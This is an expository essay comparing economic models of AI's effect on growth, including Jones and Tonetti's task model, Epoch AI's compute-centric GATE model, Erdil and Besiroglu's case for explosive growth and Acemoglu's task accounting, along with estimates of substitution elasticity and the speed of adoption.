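For each speed of automation, Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the hardest tasks: machines eventually do all of them, never do the last 3%, or come ever closer to doing everything without getting there. If past trends continue, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. For this century, the speed of automation therefore matters far more than whether some human work lasts forever.

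After that, the paths diverge. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as summarised from a talk by Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, full automation makes income infinite in about two centuries, and workers' share of it falls to zero. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually drops to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. But workers' share of income then rises towards 100%, because machines become so plentiful that their output earns almost nothing. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse while a tenth of tasks still need people, because machines are too scarce for people to be the bottleneck.

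#### How close is history to an explosion?

In the case where human tasks shrink towards zero without disappearing, growth explodes if a measure of increasing returns exceeds one. It is approximately:

increasing returns = (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

The private business data give 0.95 and the computer industry data give about 2. With the private business figure, which is just below one, growth does not explode but eventually settles at 19% a year. It rises so slowly that growth in 2075 is only 2.5% in the same scenario.

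So growth need not stay ordinary forever even if "history continues", but the long-run result is sensitive to the automation rate. In the approximate formula, halving that rate lowers the measure to 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3% a year. ChatGPT's estimates of past automation therefore largely determine whether the model predicts stagnation or a transformation.

### What does the model leave out?

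Responding to the January draft, Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that growth economists could have written the model ten years ago, since nothing in it is specific to AI. In the March draft, Jones and Tonetti added the computer scenario, which lets machines improve faster than they have in the past. This addresses part of his objection but keeps the structure he criticises.

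One of his suggestions is to add digital workers, a separate kind of labour that firms can create through investment, as in Epoch AI's GATE model. Adding them to the task formula would change little by itself, because software that does a task already counts as capital. Digital workers would matter if they could do the remaining human tasks well and firms could multiply them quickly. That would be faster automation than either of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios allows.

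Coey also argues that firms will aim innovation at bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest. The model omits this, because it assumes that each new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task. But firms had the same incentive in the past, so the historical automation rate already includes the results of their efforts. The omission would make the forecasts too low only if AI made research on bottlenecks more successful than it used to be. Coey thinks it might, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

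His objection about self-improving AI is harder to answer. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better AI speeds up research only after it has raised output, because research receives a fixed share of output. But AI companies can immediately use a new model to develop the next one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a task model to AI research itself, with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of chips for running AI. In this model, progress can sustain its own acceleration without complete automation, but only if AI improves fast enough in two ways. It has to take over more research tasks, because the tasks left to humans otherwise hold up the rest. It also has to get more work out of each chip, because the same computing power is otherwise spread over more and more tasks.

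Tadepalli estimates the speed of both improvements from recent data and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. Getting more work out of each chip is the tighter constraint in 80% of them, and published estimates of that progress differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out companies' need for chips to run training and experiments, which could slow the process. It also covers only AI research, so weak links in the rest of the economy would still limit the effect of even a sudden acceleration.

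Coey also criticizes the assumption that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. If better machines also make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks, growth could be faster. Jones and Tonetti reply, in effect, that what looks like one task is usually several. They argue that a computer does not make people better at the parts they still do themselves, and that a graduate today without a computer is probably little better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950 was.

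Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor thinks AI and robots will outperform people by about 2030 at any such task that growth requires. This forecast makes a considerable leap, because it applies a trend measured mostly on software and other cognitive tasks to physical work.

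A low σ makes any scarce input a constraint, so Bayesian Investor is also wrong to claim that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. If energy became the bottleneck instead, growth would still be limited by how quickly the economy could build power plants, though that might be much faster than people improve at their work.

Jones's main argument for slow acceleration is that earlier technologies took decades to change the economy, and none of them lifted American growth above its usual 2% for long. He concedes that AI may be different and expects it to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links delay AI's benefits but not its harms. An economy has to strengthen nearly all of its links before growth takes off, but someone can do enormous damage by using AI to break just one, for example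 by hacking the financial system.

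## What do compute-centric models predict?

Compute-centric models derive the speed of automation from the computing power available to AI, whereas Jones and Tonetti infer it from the past. The central quantity in these models is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as much computation for the same result, the effective compute from existing chips doubles.

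In these models, developers use some effective compute to train AI systems and the rest to run them. Larger training runs produce systems that can do more tasks, while the compute used to run them determines how many digital workers the economy has. A digital worker is the amount of compute needed to run AI that does one person's work. Digital workers produce output that can pay for more chips, so growth in these models accelerates well before AI can do every task.

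### From brains to Davidson's model

The approach began with comparisons between computers and brains. According to *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), Hans Moravec estimated in 1976 that the brain's visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems of the day. At the usual pace of progress, closing that gap would take about 40 years, and machine vision did become impressive around 2016. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. Her central estimate was about 3 × 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, with plausible values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

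In 2023, Tom Davidson used such estimates to build a model of the economy. His median requirement for full automation was 10³⁶ operations, a trillion times Cotra's estimate of what a human brain performs in its first 30 years. He also introduced the "FLOP gap" (FLOP stands for floating-point operations), the difference between the training compute at which AI starts to affect the economy noticeably and the compute at which it can do every task. Automation is gradual if the gap is wide, but most jobs become automatable within a few generations of AI if it is narrow. Korinek and Suh's ranking of tasks by the compute they require uses the same idea.

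### How GATE works

Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model builds on Davidson's. It has three modules, which cover AI development, automation and the wider economy.

The development module converts spending into effective compute, which equals total chip capacity multiplied by software efficiency. Better software improves every chip at once, whereas better hardware designs improve only the chips bought afterwards. Research on both has diminishing returns. Chips wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year, and rapid expansion is expensive because factories and specialised equipment take years to build.

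The automation module converts training compute, C, into the share of tasks that AI can do. With the default settings, the formula is approximately:

share of tasks = 10% + 90% × log(C ÷ 3.6×10³⁰) ÷ log(3.2×10³⁶ ÷ 3.6×10³⁰)

The share stays at 10% below the lower threshold and at 100% above the upper one. Between them, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points:

| Effective training compute | Share of tasks AI can do |
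|---|---|
| Up to 3.6 × 10³⁰ | 10% |
| 10³² | 32% |
| 10³³ | 47% |
| 10³⁴ | 62% |
| 10³⁵ | 77% |
| 3.2 × 10³⁶ | 100% |

Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues admit that they have only weak evidence for the width of the gap.

Developers can partly compensate for a small training run by letting the model run longer, as reasoning models do. In GATE, 100 times as much running compute substitutes for ten times as much training compute. Extra running compute can substitute for at most about a 316-fold increase in training compute, and automating tasks beyond that limit requires a larger training run.

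Training is a one-off cost that serves every copy of a model, but each digital worker needs its own running compute:

digital workers in a task = running compute assigned to it ÷ compute needed per worker

The easiest tasks need at least 10¹⁵ operations per worker each year and the hardest 10²⁴. GATE assumes that 10²⁸ operations a year were available for running AI at the start of 2025. Even if AI could already have done the hardest task, that much compute would have supported only 10,000 digital workers doing it.

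The economic module adds human and digital workers together within each task and combines the tasks with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and AI research to maximize a typical household's lifetime welfare.

### One pass through the loop

The default economy produces $110 trillion a year, employs 3.6 billion people and spends $200 billion a year on computing. Its largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁵ operations. To see how the modules connect, suppose spending stays at that level for one year and half of the available compute then goes to training:

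1. **Investment:** The $200 billion adds about 128% to the stock of chips, while 30% of the old stock is lost, so capacity roughly doubles. Software improves by 70%. Effective compute rises to 3.4 × 10²⁸ operations a year.
2. **Training:** Half of this produces a model with 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations of training. Running it for longer extends its reach to the equivalent of 5.3 × 10³⁰, just above the lower threshold. AI can now do 12.5% of tasks instead of 10%.
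3. **Running:** In the easiest new tasks, a digital worker needs about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a year, because the model is small for the work and has to run for a long time. The other half of the compute supports about 36 million digital workers.
4. **Output:** These workers enlarge the workforce by 1%. Capital hasn't grown, so output rises by less, about 0.7%, or roughly $700 billion a year.

The planner can then invest part of the extra output in more chips and a larger model, which needs less running time per task. With returns this high, the planner benefits from spending far more from the beginning, even though a hundredfold increase in chip spending would add only about four times as many chips in the first year.

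The training step accounts for much of the speed the model predicts. The largest training run at the start used only 0.5% of a year's available compute, so the planner can make the next one more than 300 times larger almost immediately.

### Why growth rises before full automation

In the default simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, the usual definition of "explosive", requires AI to do 50% to 70% of tasks. The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year.

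Weak links are less restrictive here than they might seem, because automating some tasks frees people to do the others. GATE includes two extreme cases. In one, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks at once and without any loss of productivity. In the other, they never work again. If digital workers are unlimited in the automated tasks and other capital stays fixed, the production formula gives these levels of output, relative to the starting point:

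| Share of tasks AI does | All displaced workers move | No displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 38 | 9.0 |

If AI went from doing 10% of tasks to 30% in two years, the economy would therefore grow about 23% a year if all displaced workers moved to other tasks, and 13% if none did. People do retrain and change jobs, but slowly, so actual growth should lie between these figures. Growth can be very fast long before AI does the last 10% of tasks, though those tasks matter greatly for how rich the economy eventually becomes.

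Potlogea and Ho also simulate an economy in which displaced workers don't move, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and investors see an even chance that automation will stop at 30%. Growth is still 12% when AI does 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth of East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and becomes explosive around full automation.

GATE's default simulation predicts that the world will invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth rate extremely unlikely and aren't sure why the predicted investment is so far from actual investment. They conclude that it is unjustified to be confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it is impossible. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI recommends using GATE to study general patterns and warns that the numbers are much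 less reliable.

### What GATE leaves out

GATE ranks a fixed list of tasks by difficulty alone. It doesn't distinguish physical from cognitive work, and people never get new tasks. In the model, an AI agent that reorganises a workflow therefore has no effect beyond the tasks it automates. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the model lets software replace people at every task, although many jobs would need robots as well. Because a planner makes all the decisions, the model has no markets and can't predict wages.

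The predictions are weakest near and after full automation. AI improves chips and AI software in GATE, but it doesn't speed up research in the rest of the economy. Growth therefore levels off after full automation, and Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues want to test whether this result holds in a model with broader research. They left such research out partly because it can make output infinite, which their method can't handle. They also cite evidence that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Full automation would take a run of about 10³⁰ operations, which is within that range, even if software reached its default ceiling of 10,000 times today's efficiency and running the AI for longer helped as much as the model allows.

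In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for its attention to bottlenecks and for separating hardware improvements from software improvements, which he had not seen earlier economic models do. His most important criticism is that GATE uses one constant number to describe how well human and AI work complement each other. As Ide and Talamàs show, AI that helps experts at first may later replace or supervise them. Golub thinks allowing for such changes could alter many of GATE's main predictions. He also objects to describing digital workers as something an economy accumulates, because it accumulates chips and algorithms and can start or stop a digital worker at any moment.

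Golub would also like a fuller account of new tasks, a clearer explanation of why a larger model needs less computation per task, and experiments with taxes and subsidies. He notes that AI companies may invest more than is good for society, because some of the risks they create fall on others.

Benzell and Fradkin are more critical of GATE in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Benzell points out that it uses the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Both economists think the curve relating compute to automated tasks has little justification. When Benzell entered the most pessimistic settings the online version allows, it still predicted 10% growth by 2030. This is a serious weakness in a tool for comparing scenarios, because a user can't explore a future in which AI fails to transform the economy.

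### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) makes the argument for very fast growth without GATE, using three simpler models that all treat AI as labour an economy can produce.

One argument for accelerating growth relies on the feedback between output and research in growth models. Using a standard estimate of how quickly ideas become harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling the number of workers and machines, with no new ideas, multiplies output by at least 1.6.

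Another leaves out new ideas and asks only how cheaply an economy can add digital workers. With American figures for labour and capital, growth exceeds 30% a year if:

cost per digital worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu put the brain's computing power at 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would cost about $15,000 at the chip prices of the time. The economy would then need to invest 20% of its output, which many countries already do. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost would be $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all of its output. Falling chip prices would lower the required share. If every digital worker also needed a $100,000 robot to do physical work, roughly the price of an industrial welding robot, the share would rise from 20% to 83%.

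The remaining model allows some tasks to stay with people permanently. If AI supplies unlimited amounts of the other tasks, and people and machines move freely to the tasks that remain, then:

increase in output = (1 ÷ human share of tasks)^(1/(1 − σ))

If 10% of tasks remain unautomated and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Even that increase produces explosive growth only if it happens within about 18 years, so the outcome depends on the speed of automation. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than the other two.

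They examine nine objections and think most are unlikely to prevent explosive growth:

- **Regulation:** Governments could restrict large training runs or reserve some work for people. But such rules would have to hold across countries for decades, while better algorithms made AI cheaper to train and the rewards for breaking ranks grew.
- **Land and energy:** Both will eventually limit growth. However, cities and other built-up land cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly a thousand times the energy people use.
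- **Slow automation:** Some tasks, especially physical ones, may need far more compute or data than others. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition would take 30 to 40 years at most, with growth concentrated towards the end, when automation removes the last bottlenecks.
- **Unreliable AI:** If people have to supervise a quarter of all tasks and σ is one third, the formula gives only an eightfold increase in output. Growth would then be explosive only if the whole change took less than eight years.

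The last objection is stronger than Erdil and Besiroglu's rating suggests, given how often people still have to check agents' work. Several of the objections also depend on the same unknown, σ, so they could all be right together. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100.

### Is compute a good measure of the ability to do jobs?

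Compute-centric forecasts depend on a stable relationship between effective compute and the work AI can do. Recent evidence shows that raw computing power, at least, is a poor guide to that work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. He adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than twice the 5 × 10²⁵ operations with which GATE starts in 2025. Over the same year, the best score on real freelance projects rose from 4% to 41%.

 

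This is consistent with GATE, because effective compute already includes algorithms. But it means that algorithms, which outsiders have to estimate, explain more of the progress than spending on chips, which they can observe. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. In GATE, software initially improves by 70% a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure at 16 to 60 times, compared with three times in older research.

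Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations after two years of progress at each of these rates, and runs it for as long as GATE allows. GATE's default formula then gives:

| Annual gain from algorithms | Effective training compute | Share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 10% |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 10% |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 15% |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 33% |

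The last two rows are probably too high. MIRI's figures measure how cheaply developers can match what earlier models could do, and those savings may not extend to new abilities. But the table shows that GATE's prediction for a single year can range from almost no new automation to a third of all tasks, depending on a number researchers disagree on. Even the sixfold estimate fits poorly with GATE's defaults, since at that pace software would reach its assumed ceiling in about five years.

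Forecasts based on effective compute also risk circular reasoning. Epoch AI infers software progress from the growth in capabilities that training compute doesn't explain. If a forecaster adds that progress to effective compute, the total will match past capabilities almost by construction, so the match isn't evidence that effective compute predicts capabilities. Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have usually been too high, which would make outsiders underestimate the contribution of algorithms. And a single multiplier can't describe every improvement, because some improvements depend on model size. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a greater advantage over its predecessor in larger models.

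#### What pretraining loss adds

A more direct measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this measure for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

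Each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. If that relationship still held, effective compute would have to be growing by at least seven times as many orders of magnitude each year as before. In GATE, this would make automation happen much sooner. It would also increase the number of digital workers if the new methods reduced the compute needed to run models as well as to train them.

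However, the data cover one company and test the models only on its own code. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up, and extrapolating it would be a mistake.

Loss also doesn't measure the effect of later training, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from later training. Epoch AI similarly finds that its capability index rose 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

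In 2026, loss fell much faster than before, while two broad capability indices stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer answers. The jump in freelance results came partly from giving the agents better tools and more time. A forecaster who knew only a model's effective compute would have struggled to predict all three results.

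#### Do better algorithms make chips less important?

Algorithmic progress may itself depend on compute, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this dependence, so slower growth in compute also slows the improvement of algorithms. In GATE, by contrast, software research needs only money, and the planner divides chips between training and running AI without setting any aside for experiments. If experiments are the main constraint, GATE overstates how much algorithmic progress money can buy. But progress could be faster than GATE allows, even without a large increase in chips, if AI learns to do more of the research with fewer experiments.

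## Why do the forecasts differ so much?

Acemoglu expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, while GATE's default simulation has the world economy growing by more than 20% a year. Forecasters disagree about how capable AI will become, and also about what capable AI would do to the economy. To separate these questions, we can apply each approach to the same scenario, in which AI can do every task in jobs that together earn a third of all labour income.

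### One scenario, five results

Acemoglu's method multiplies the share of work that AI automates by the cost saving. If 33% of work is exposed to AI and firms automate 23% of that, the part he estimates is worth automating, his cost saving of 14.4% gives a gain of 1.1% (0.33 × 0.23 × 0.144). If firms automate all of the exposed work at the same saving, the gain is 4.8%.

These figures assume that AI saves about a quarter of labour costs. If AI does the work for almost nothing, and we leave out capital so that labour is the only cost, the same method gives a gain of 33%.

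The CES formula gives more. With σ at one half:

1/Y = (1/3)/A + (2/3)/H

Here A is how much of each automated task is done, and H is how much of each human task is done. Both start at one, so output, Y, is also one. When AI makes A unlimited, the A term disappears and output becomes 1.5 × H. If displaced workers stay idle, H remains at one and output is 1.5. If they all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the same workforce is spread over two-thirds as many tasks, so H rises to 1.5 and output to 2.25.

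| Assumptions | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's cost saving, 23% of the work worth automating | 1.1% |
| Acemoglu's cost saving, all of the work automated | 4.8% |
| Free AI labour, share-times-saving method | 33% |
| Free AI labour, CES formula, displaced workers idle | 50% |
| Free AI labour, CES formula, displaced workers move | 125% |

In both CES cases, people who still have work earn 2.25 times as much as before. But if displaced workers stay idle, a third of the workforce earns nothing.

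Leaving out capital makes the gains look larger. Labour receives roughly 60% of income, so a third of labour income is a fifth of total income. If displaced workers stay idle, including capital reduces the estimated rise in output from 50% to 25%.

#### From a third to everything

Treating AI's output as unlimited adds little error to a forecast when AI does a third of tasks, because the supply of human labor still limits production. As AI does more of the tasks, the amount of computing power matters more. The next table shows output relative to an economy without AI for different numbers of digital workers, assuming that each is as productive as a person and that people work wherever they are most useful.

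| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 digital workers per person | 100 per person | 1,000 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 |
| 100% | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

When AI can do a third of tasks, a hundredfold increase in compute adds about 2% to output. When it can do 90%, the first tenfold increase in compute multiplies output by five, but the next less than doubles it. When it can do all tasks, output grows almost in proportion to compute. With 100 digital workers per person, a person's wage is about 30 times its original level when AI can do 90% of tasks, but returns to its original level when AI can do them all.

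Much of the disagreement about growth is therefore about which row of this table to study. Acemoglu's calculation covers a few per cent of tasks, where the cost saving matters most. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend on how long the economy takes to get past the last weak links, and the most dramatic compute-centric forecasts depend on the economy getting close to the bottom row.

### The same list of tasks

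| | Task accounting (Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel) | Growth model (Jones and Tonetti) | Compute-centric model (GATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that AI automates | A task in a current job description | A broad task that has always existed | A task ranked by the compute it requires |
| What drives automation | What AI can do at a profit | Research that improves machines faster than people | Spending on chips and AI research |
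| Displaced workers | Find other work, which the formula doesn't track | Move freely to the remaining tasks | Either all move at once or never work again |
| Redesigned workflows | Left out of the central estimates | Only as new procedures for old tasks | Left out |
| Growth | About 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points a year extra | 2.5% a year by 2075, or almost 10% by 2040 if all machines improve like computers | Can exceed 20% a year when AI does 30% of tasks |
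| Wages | Rise or fall, depending on cost savings and lost tasks | Labour share can stay steady, fall to zero or approach 100% | No prediction |

Task-based, growth-based and compute-centric forecasts usually start from a fixed list of tasks. They differ in what sets the speed of automation, but in all three, AI automates tasks.

Jones and Tonetti come closest to allowing for redesign, but in their model a new procedure is mathematically the same as a more productive machine or worker in one task. The model can't represent an agent that merges three tasks into one, because all three tasks remain and someone or something still has to do each of them. They explored a version in which new products bring new tasks, but it complicated the model considerably, and they left it for later research.

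A fixed list of tasks also hides the difference between automating whole jobs and parts of jobs, because the share of tasks automated can be the same in both cases. If AI does a third of everyone's work, people can spend more time on the rest without changing occupation, and the gain of 125% is at least conceivable. If AI does all the work of a third of the workforce, those people have to find and learn new jobs first, and the gain may be closer to 50%.

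### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

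Even then, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% in the forecast that assumed no particular scenario. The economy would be about 25% larger in 2050 at the higher rate than at the lower one. Our scenario gives the same gain from automating a third of labour when we include capital and assume every displaced worker stays idle, although the 2.5% forecast already allows for some AI progress.

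Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights that only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts lies between the scenarios. Forecasters would therefore disagree nearly as much even if they agreed on AI's abilities in 2030.

The figure probably understates how much views about AI matter. The scenarios stop in 2030 but the forecasts run to 2050, so two economists who accept the same scenario may still expect very different AI in 2045. Karger and colleagues also reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and technical integration could delay the use of AI. The disagreement that remains within a scenario therefore reflects different views about AI after 2030, its adoption and the economy itself.

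### How weak are the weak links?

*Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) provides some of the best recent evidence that σ is below one, using data on 61 American industries from 1987 to 2021. In the two versions of the model that fit best, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is between 0.42 and 0.48. Young also cites a review of 3,186 earlier estimates, three-quarters of which are below one. The review's estimate is about 0.5 after correcting for publication bias. Jones and Tonetti take a mean of 0.3 from the same review.

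These differences matter little at first but enormously later. If AI's output is unlimited and all displaced workers move, output relative to the starting point is:

| σ | AI does a third of tasks | AI does 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.8 | 27 |
| 0.45 (close to Young's estimates) | 2.1 | 66 |
| 0.6 (GATE) | 2.8 | 316 |
| 0.87 | 23 | 49 million |

The last row uses the top of a range that another review gives as plausible for the United States. No economy could grow 49-million-fold, so the assumption of unlimited AI output cannot hold at that value.

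#### Why σ is hard to measure

Young's data give very different values of σ depending on what is assumed about technology. Between 1987 and 2021, capital per worker grew by 1.7% a year, while wages rose by 0.9% a year relative to the cost of capital. If technology favoured neither capital nor labour, σ is 1.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.9. If technology raised the productivity of labour 2.4 percentage points a year faster than that of capital, the same figures give a σ of 0.45.

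To choose between such explanations, Young assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labour and purchased inputs are unrelated. He tests how much his conclusions depend on this assumption, but concedes that trusting the exact estimates requires "restrictive articles of faith".

Young's preferred estimate also implies that the productivity of capital fell by about 1% a year. A task model can explain this decline even though machines were improving rapidly, because each task gets less capital when machines take over more tasks. It is less clear how much this shift of tasks to machines contributed to growth. It accounts for at most a third of productivity growth in Young's best-fitting version and nearly all of it in the runner-up.

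These estimates are all for capital and labour, whereas forecasters need σ for tasks, which is usually lower. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian finds in European data that information technology and intellectual property together substitute readily for labour, while traditional capital complements it. AI may resemble software more than traditional capital. But even if software replaces workers easily, σ for tasks could still be low, because software may take over many tasks that each remain essential.

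#### Would σ stay the same after a redesign?

Past estimates describe workflows that people designed around the technology of the time. *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2015) analyses how the choice of technology affects the long-run elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. A firm that can choose a new workflow has more ways to replace people than a firm that can only adjust its present one.

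A redesign can also change how much human work a product needs, even if σ stays the same. An insurer might pay all small claims automatically, so that nobody has to decide them. With σ at one half and unlimited AI, reducing the human share of tasks from 10% to 5% raises output from 100 to 400 times its starting level. If agents need so much checking that the human share rises to 20%, output reaches only 25 times its starting level. Estimating σ accurately from past data would not let us predict whether the human share will fall or rise.

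### Physical work

If half of all labour is physical and AI does the other half for free, output in the CES formula with σ at one half doubles if displaced workers stay idle and quadruples if they all move to physical work. Either gain would be extraordinary, but it would happen only once. Further growth would depend on robots or on better ways for people to do physical work.

Potlogea and Ho say that uncertainty about the cost of automating physical tasks may also be one reason investors spend so much less on AI than the amount GATE calculates as optimal.

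However, physical work can't explain all of the economists' caution. Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario includes robots that can help in any home or factory in the world, but the median economist expected growth of only 3.5%.

### The speed of automation

The same gain can look like ordinary growth or an explosion, depending on how long it takes. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines initially take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year in the private-business case and 4% in the computer-industry case. In GATE, once training runs pass the lower threshold, automating a third of the remaining tasks requires about a hundredfold increase in effective compute. If better algorithms alone multiply effective compute by six each year, that increase takes 2.6 years.

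| Pace | Years to automate a third of the remaining tasks | Extra growth a year if displaced workers move | If they stay idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business since 1950 | 24 | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Computer industry | 10 | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| GATE's formula, with sixfold algorithmic progress | 2.6 | 37% | 17% |

These growth rates come from the CES formula with σ at one half and free AI labour, not from the models' own forecasts. Changing only the pace of automation can change annual growth about tenfold. The last row is also the least realistic about workers, since few people could learn a new occupation in 2.6 years.

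### How quickly would firms adopt it?

The GATE row measures when AI becomes able to do tasks, but firms may take much longer to use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit this transformation more than technical progress will.

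Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't treat this bottleneck as permanent, and want researchers to study how to make trials faster. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* classes even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

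Many economists reason in the same way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of Karger and colleagues' survey, some respondents pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity only decades after they spread. Others mentioned that power plants and data centres take years to build.

#### Hiring an agent instead of installing a tool

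The opposing case is that firms need to reorganise much less for an AI that can fill a whole role. Factory owners had to rearrange their factories to get the full benefit of electric motors, but an agent that can do everything an employee does could use the same software, follow the same instructions and report to the same manager. The firm could take it on much like a contractor, without working out which tasks to separate from the rest of the job. The agent could also make linked decisions itself, such as what to recommend and what to stock, so the firm wouldn't have to change how its managers communicate.

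This argument is strongest for freelance work, where clients already send a brief and receive files. It is weaker for salaried jobs, which may involve confidential systems, legal responsibility and knowledge that nobody has written down. It also assumes an agent that doesn't yet exist. None of the models in Epoch AI's recent tests met the standard for an employee, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents had written.

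GATE doesn't settle the matter, because Potlogea and Ho added obstacles to investment and to workers changing jobs, but no delay between AI becoming able to do a task and a firm deciding to use it.

Easy adoption doesn't guarantee large gains. Suppose an analyst takes three days to write a report and a committee takes two days to approve it. An agent that writes the report in an hour cuts the total from five days to just over two. To go faster, the firm has to change how it approves reports, and Kapoor and colleagues expect that kind of organisational change to be slow. Firms might therefore replace employees quickly while output rises slowly, in which case both sides would be partly right. That would be worse for workers than either slow adoption or rapid growth.

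### When do experts expect AI to do most office work?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, gives dates for a milestone close to whole-job automation. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
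- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

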